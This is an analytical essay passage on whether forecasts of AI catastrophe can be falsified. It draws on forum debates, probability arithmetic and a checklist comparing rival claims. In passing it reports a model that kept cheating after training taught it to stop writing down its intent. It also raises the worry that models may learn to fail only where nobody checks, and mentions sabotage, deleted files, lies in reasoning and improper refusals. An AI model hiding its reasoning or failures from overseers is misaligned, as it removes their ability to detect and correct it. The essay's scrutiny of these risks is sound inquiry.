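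Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* did make dated predictions, defended MIRI differently. He argued that a claim is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival theory that predicts the same things. His example was a cartoon of a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will grow and kill the dog is making a testable prediction against anyone who thinks the fire will go out. But if the rival agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, they have nothing to test until the dog either dies or survives.

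Kokotajlo said that if the forecast of doom is untestable relative to the forecast of survival, the forecast of survival is equally untestable relative to the forecast of doom. In his view, people who reject doom as unfalsifiable should instead say that they found it less likely to begin with and expect to see nothing that changes their minds. He was also annoyed by the history of the debate. As he tells it, most people first said that human-level AI was not coming and would not kill everyone if it did. When human-level AI began to look likely, they kept the second claim and complained that nobody could test the alternative.

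Another forum user rejected the symmetry between a claim and its denial with a religious example. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute "Jesus will not come again", but a day without his return would not refute "Jesus will come again", so tomorrow's events could refute only the denial. Kokotajlo replied that a believer must give some probability to a return tomorrow, so each day without one counts slightly against the belief, and enough such days could nearly refute it.

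An observation that favours one theory must count against the other to the same degree, so if one can be tested against the other, both can. But some possible observations may be stronger evidence than others. The worried forecasters put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. A catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the sceptics, if anyone survived to observe it, while reaching 2100 without one would be only weak evidence against the worried forecasters.

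Suppose a vague theory gives each of two possible results a 50 per cent chance, and a rival gives 95 per cent to the one that occurs. The vague theory's odds against the rival then fall by nearly half. A theory compatible with every result can therefore still lose credibility, provided that its supporters wrote down their probabilities beforehand. Otherwise, they can claim afterwards that they had expected the result all along.

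Kokotajlo thought complaints about falsifiability are most useful for judging people. Pundits and fortune-tellers avoid saying anything that could set them apart from their listeners, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual in this respect, but below some others who worry about AI.

### True theories that nobody could test

The researcher Vojta Kovařík asked forum users for theories that are now known to be true but that people in another time or place could not have tested. His best example was Newton's theory of gravity, for people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They see things fall, but they never see two objects attract each other. "Things just fall down" looks simpler than Newton's theory and explains everything they can observe without special equipment.

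Another candidate was the harm done by eating a lot of sugar, in an age when nobody could get much. Another was the existence of distant galaxies. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of space will have carried every galaxy outside our local group out of sight. Astronomers living then would have good evidence for the false conclusion that all the matter in the universe sits in one lump.

Kovařík admitted that his examples were imperfect. For instance, the people who could not get much sugar might have tested the claim by harvesting sugar cane and feeding it to someone. Like the hand-picked lists of old alarms, his collection can't show how often such theories are true, because he looked only for true ones. The examples do show that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it yet, so we can't conclude that a claim is false just because we can't check it. One participant noted that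 this inference would also lead to a contradiction, because if a claim is untestable then so is its denial, and the two can't both be false.

Another participant suggested being suspicious of high confidence in a claim that nobody can check, and Kovařík agreed. If a physicist in the bunker proposed that all objects attract one another, it would be a brilliant guess. But if the physicist were 99 per cent sure of it, the other residents could reasonably ask why.

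Someone who starts by giving a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach 10 per cent, and a ratio of about 9,800 to reach 99 per cent.

Argument can justify some confidence without new observations. One forum user reasoned that if MIRI's staff grew more confident by observing the world, other observations would have made them less confident, so their view must have been testable all along. Someone else replied that mathematicians learn things overnight without observing anything new. That is true, but others can check a mathematician's proof line by line, and arguments about the motives of future machines are much looser. If a conclusion needs five steps and each is 95 per cent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is 77 per cent likely. For the conclusion to be 99 per cent likely, each step has to be about 99.8 per cent likely.

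According to a forum user, Soares says that his case does not depend on a single chain, because several routes lead to disaster. If three independent routes each had an 80 per cent chance of leading to disaster, the overall chance would be 99.2 per cent. But if all three depend on training producing drives nobody intended, and that is 90 per cent likely, the overall chance from these routes can't exceed 90 per cent. High confidence in an untestable claim may also come from a model's assumptions rather than from anything observed, as with the economists' "dark matter".

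### Checking a "not yet"

Four questions help to separate a sound "not yet" from an evasive one. First, have the claim's supporters stated when the risk rises? If not, nobody can work out how much of the danger has already passed. Second, was the quiet period probable under the claim as people stated it beforehand? Third, does the claim differ from its rivals on anything that people will see sooner? A crux is possible only if it does. Fourth, did its supporters name in advance a result that would lower their confidence?

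A catastrophe claim may be impossible to test early, through no fault of the person making it. It then deserves less confidence. But anyone can say in advance what result would count against their claim, and refusing to do so is a much worse sign than lacking an early test.

| | The book's thesis | 10 per cent within a decade | Gradual correction will keep AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the risk rise? | Once AI could kill everyone and resist correction, with no measurable threshold | With systems that improve themselves, but with no breakdown by year | Gradually, with no stated point at which correction would stop working |
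| Was quiet so far probable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it differ from rivals on anything sooner? | Yes from "AI is easy to make nice", but hardly from gradual correction | Hardly, against a forecast of 1 per cent | Yes, failures should become visible well before any could be fatal |
| Do supporters name what would lower it? | Not the authors, though a defender offered two results | Not in the published reports | Not in the critics' essay |

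If no system can yet kill everyone, the absence of a catastrophe so far is what Yudkowsky and Soares should expect under their book's thesis, and they can fairly say so. But outside observers could not tell when a system had gained that ability. Without some measurable sign of it, a defender of the thesis could keep answering "not yet" for as long as people survived, even if systems had become very powerful.

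Neither the supplement's page on friendly AI nor its page on warning shots gives a result that would lower the authors' confidence. When the alignment researcher asked for one, a defender of the book gave two. The first was that models almost never fail at safety tasks within their abilities, where failures include improper refusals, deleted files and lies in their written reasoning. The second was that humans completely understand how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. The defender said that either result would "substantially" change their expectations, but probably not their overall view. Another participant then warned that pushing failure rates towards zero may only teach models to fail where nobody checks.

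That warning is sensible, and there is evidence for it from the model that kept cheating after training taught it to stop writing down its intention to cheat. But if high failure rates are taken to show that alignment is hard, and low ones that models are hiding their failures, the rates can't support the thesis. Defenders of the thesis could avoid this problem by saying beforehand which tests they would trust, such as tests the developers had never seen.

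A claim of a 10 per cent chance within a decade, like Hubinger's, does only slightly better on these questions. It has a deadline, but no list of results that would change the estimate. It is easier to accept mainly because it is a much more modest claim, which a weak argument and some indirect evidence may be enough to support.

The forecaster could easily improve the claim by saying, for instance, that nine-tenths of the risk comes after AI systems can do most AI research without help, and that the estimate would fall to 5 per cent if two generations of such systems passed independent audits without attempting sabotage. Other people might reject those numbers, but they would know when to revisit them.

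The claim that gradual correction will keep AI safe should face the same test, but Barnett and his co-authors do not apply it. They present each failure that developers find and patch as a sign that the process is working, and finding no failures would also look like good news. They do not say what pattern of failures would show that correction was falling behind, so their position can accommodate unfavorable evidence in much the same way as the catastrophe claims they criticize.

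Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics on more of the facts than it seems. The critics say that OpenAI made its models more controllable by patching problems as they arose, without discovering any "solution to AI alignment". Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning what caused it. They contrast this with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, when engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the seven spacecraft that NASA later sent to land on the Moon did so. Patching has clearly helped with today's systems, but we can't tell from that whether it would be enough for systems able to kill everyone.

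The alignment researcher made a testable case for gradual correction. Dangerous tendencies may grow, shrink or stay the same from one model to the next, the researcher said, but people will be able to observe them well before superintelligence arrives. The researcher also doubted that any safety method would work one day and fail completely after one more short training run. Either prediction could be proved wrong before a catastrophe, while people could still respond. For example, if auditors discovered that a harmful goal had survived unnoticed through three generations of widely used models, the case for relying on gradual correction would be much weaker.
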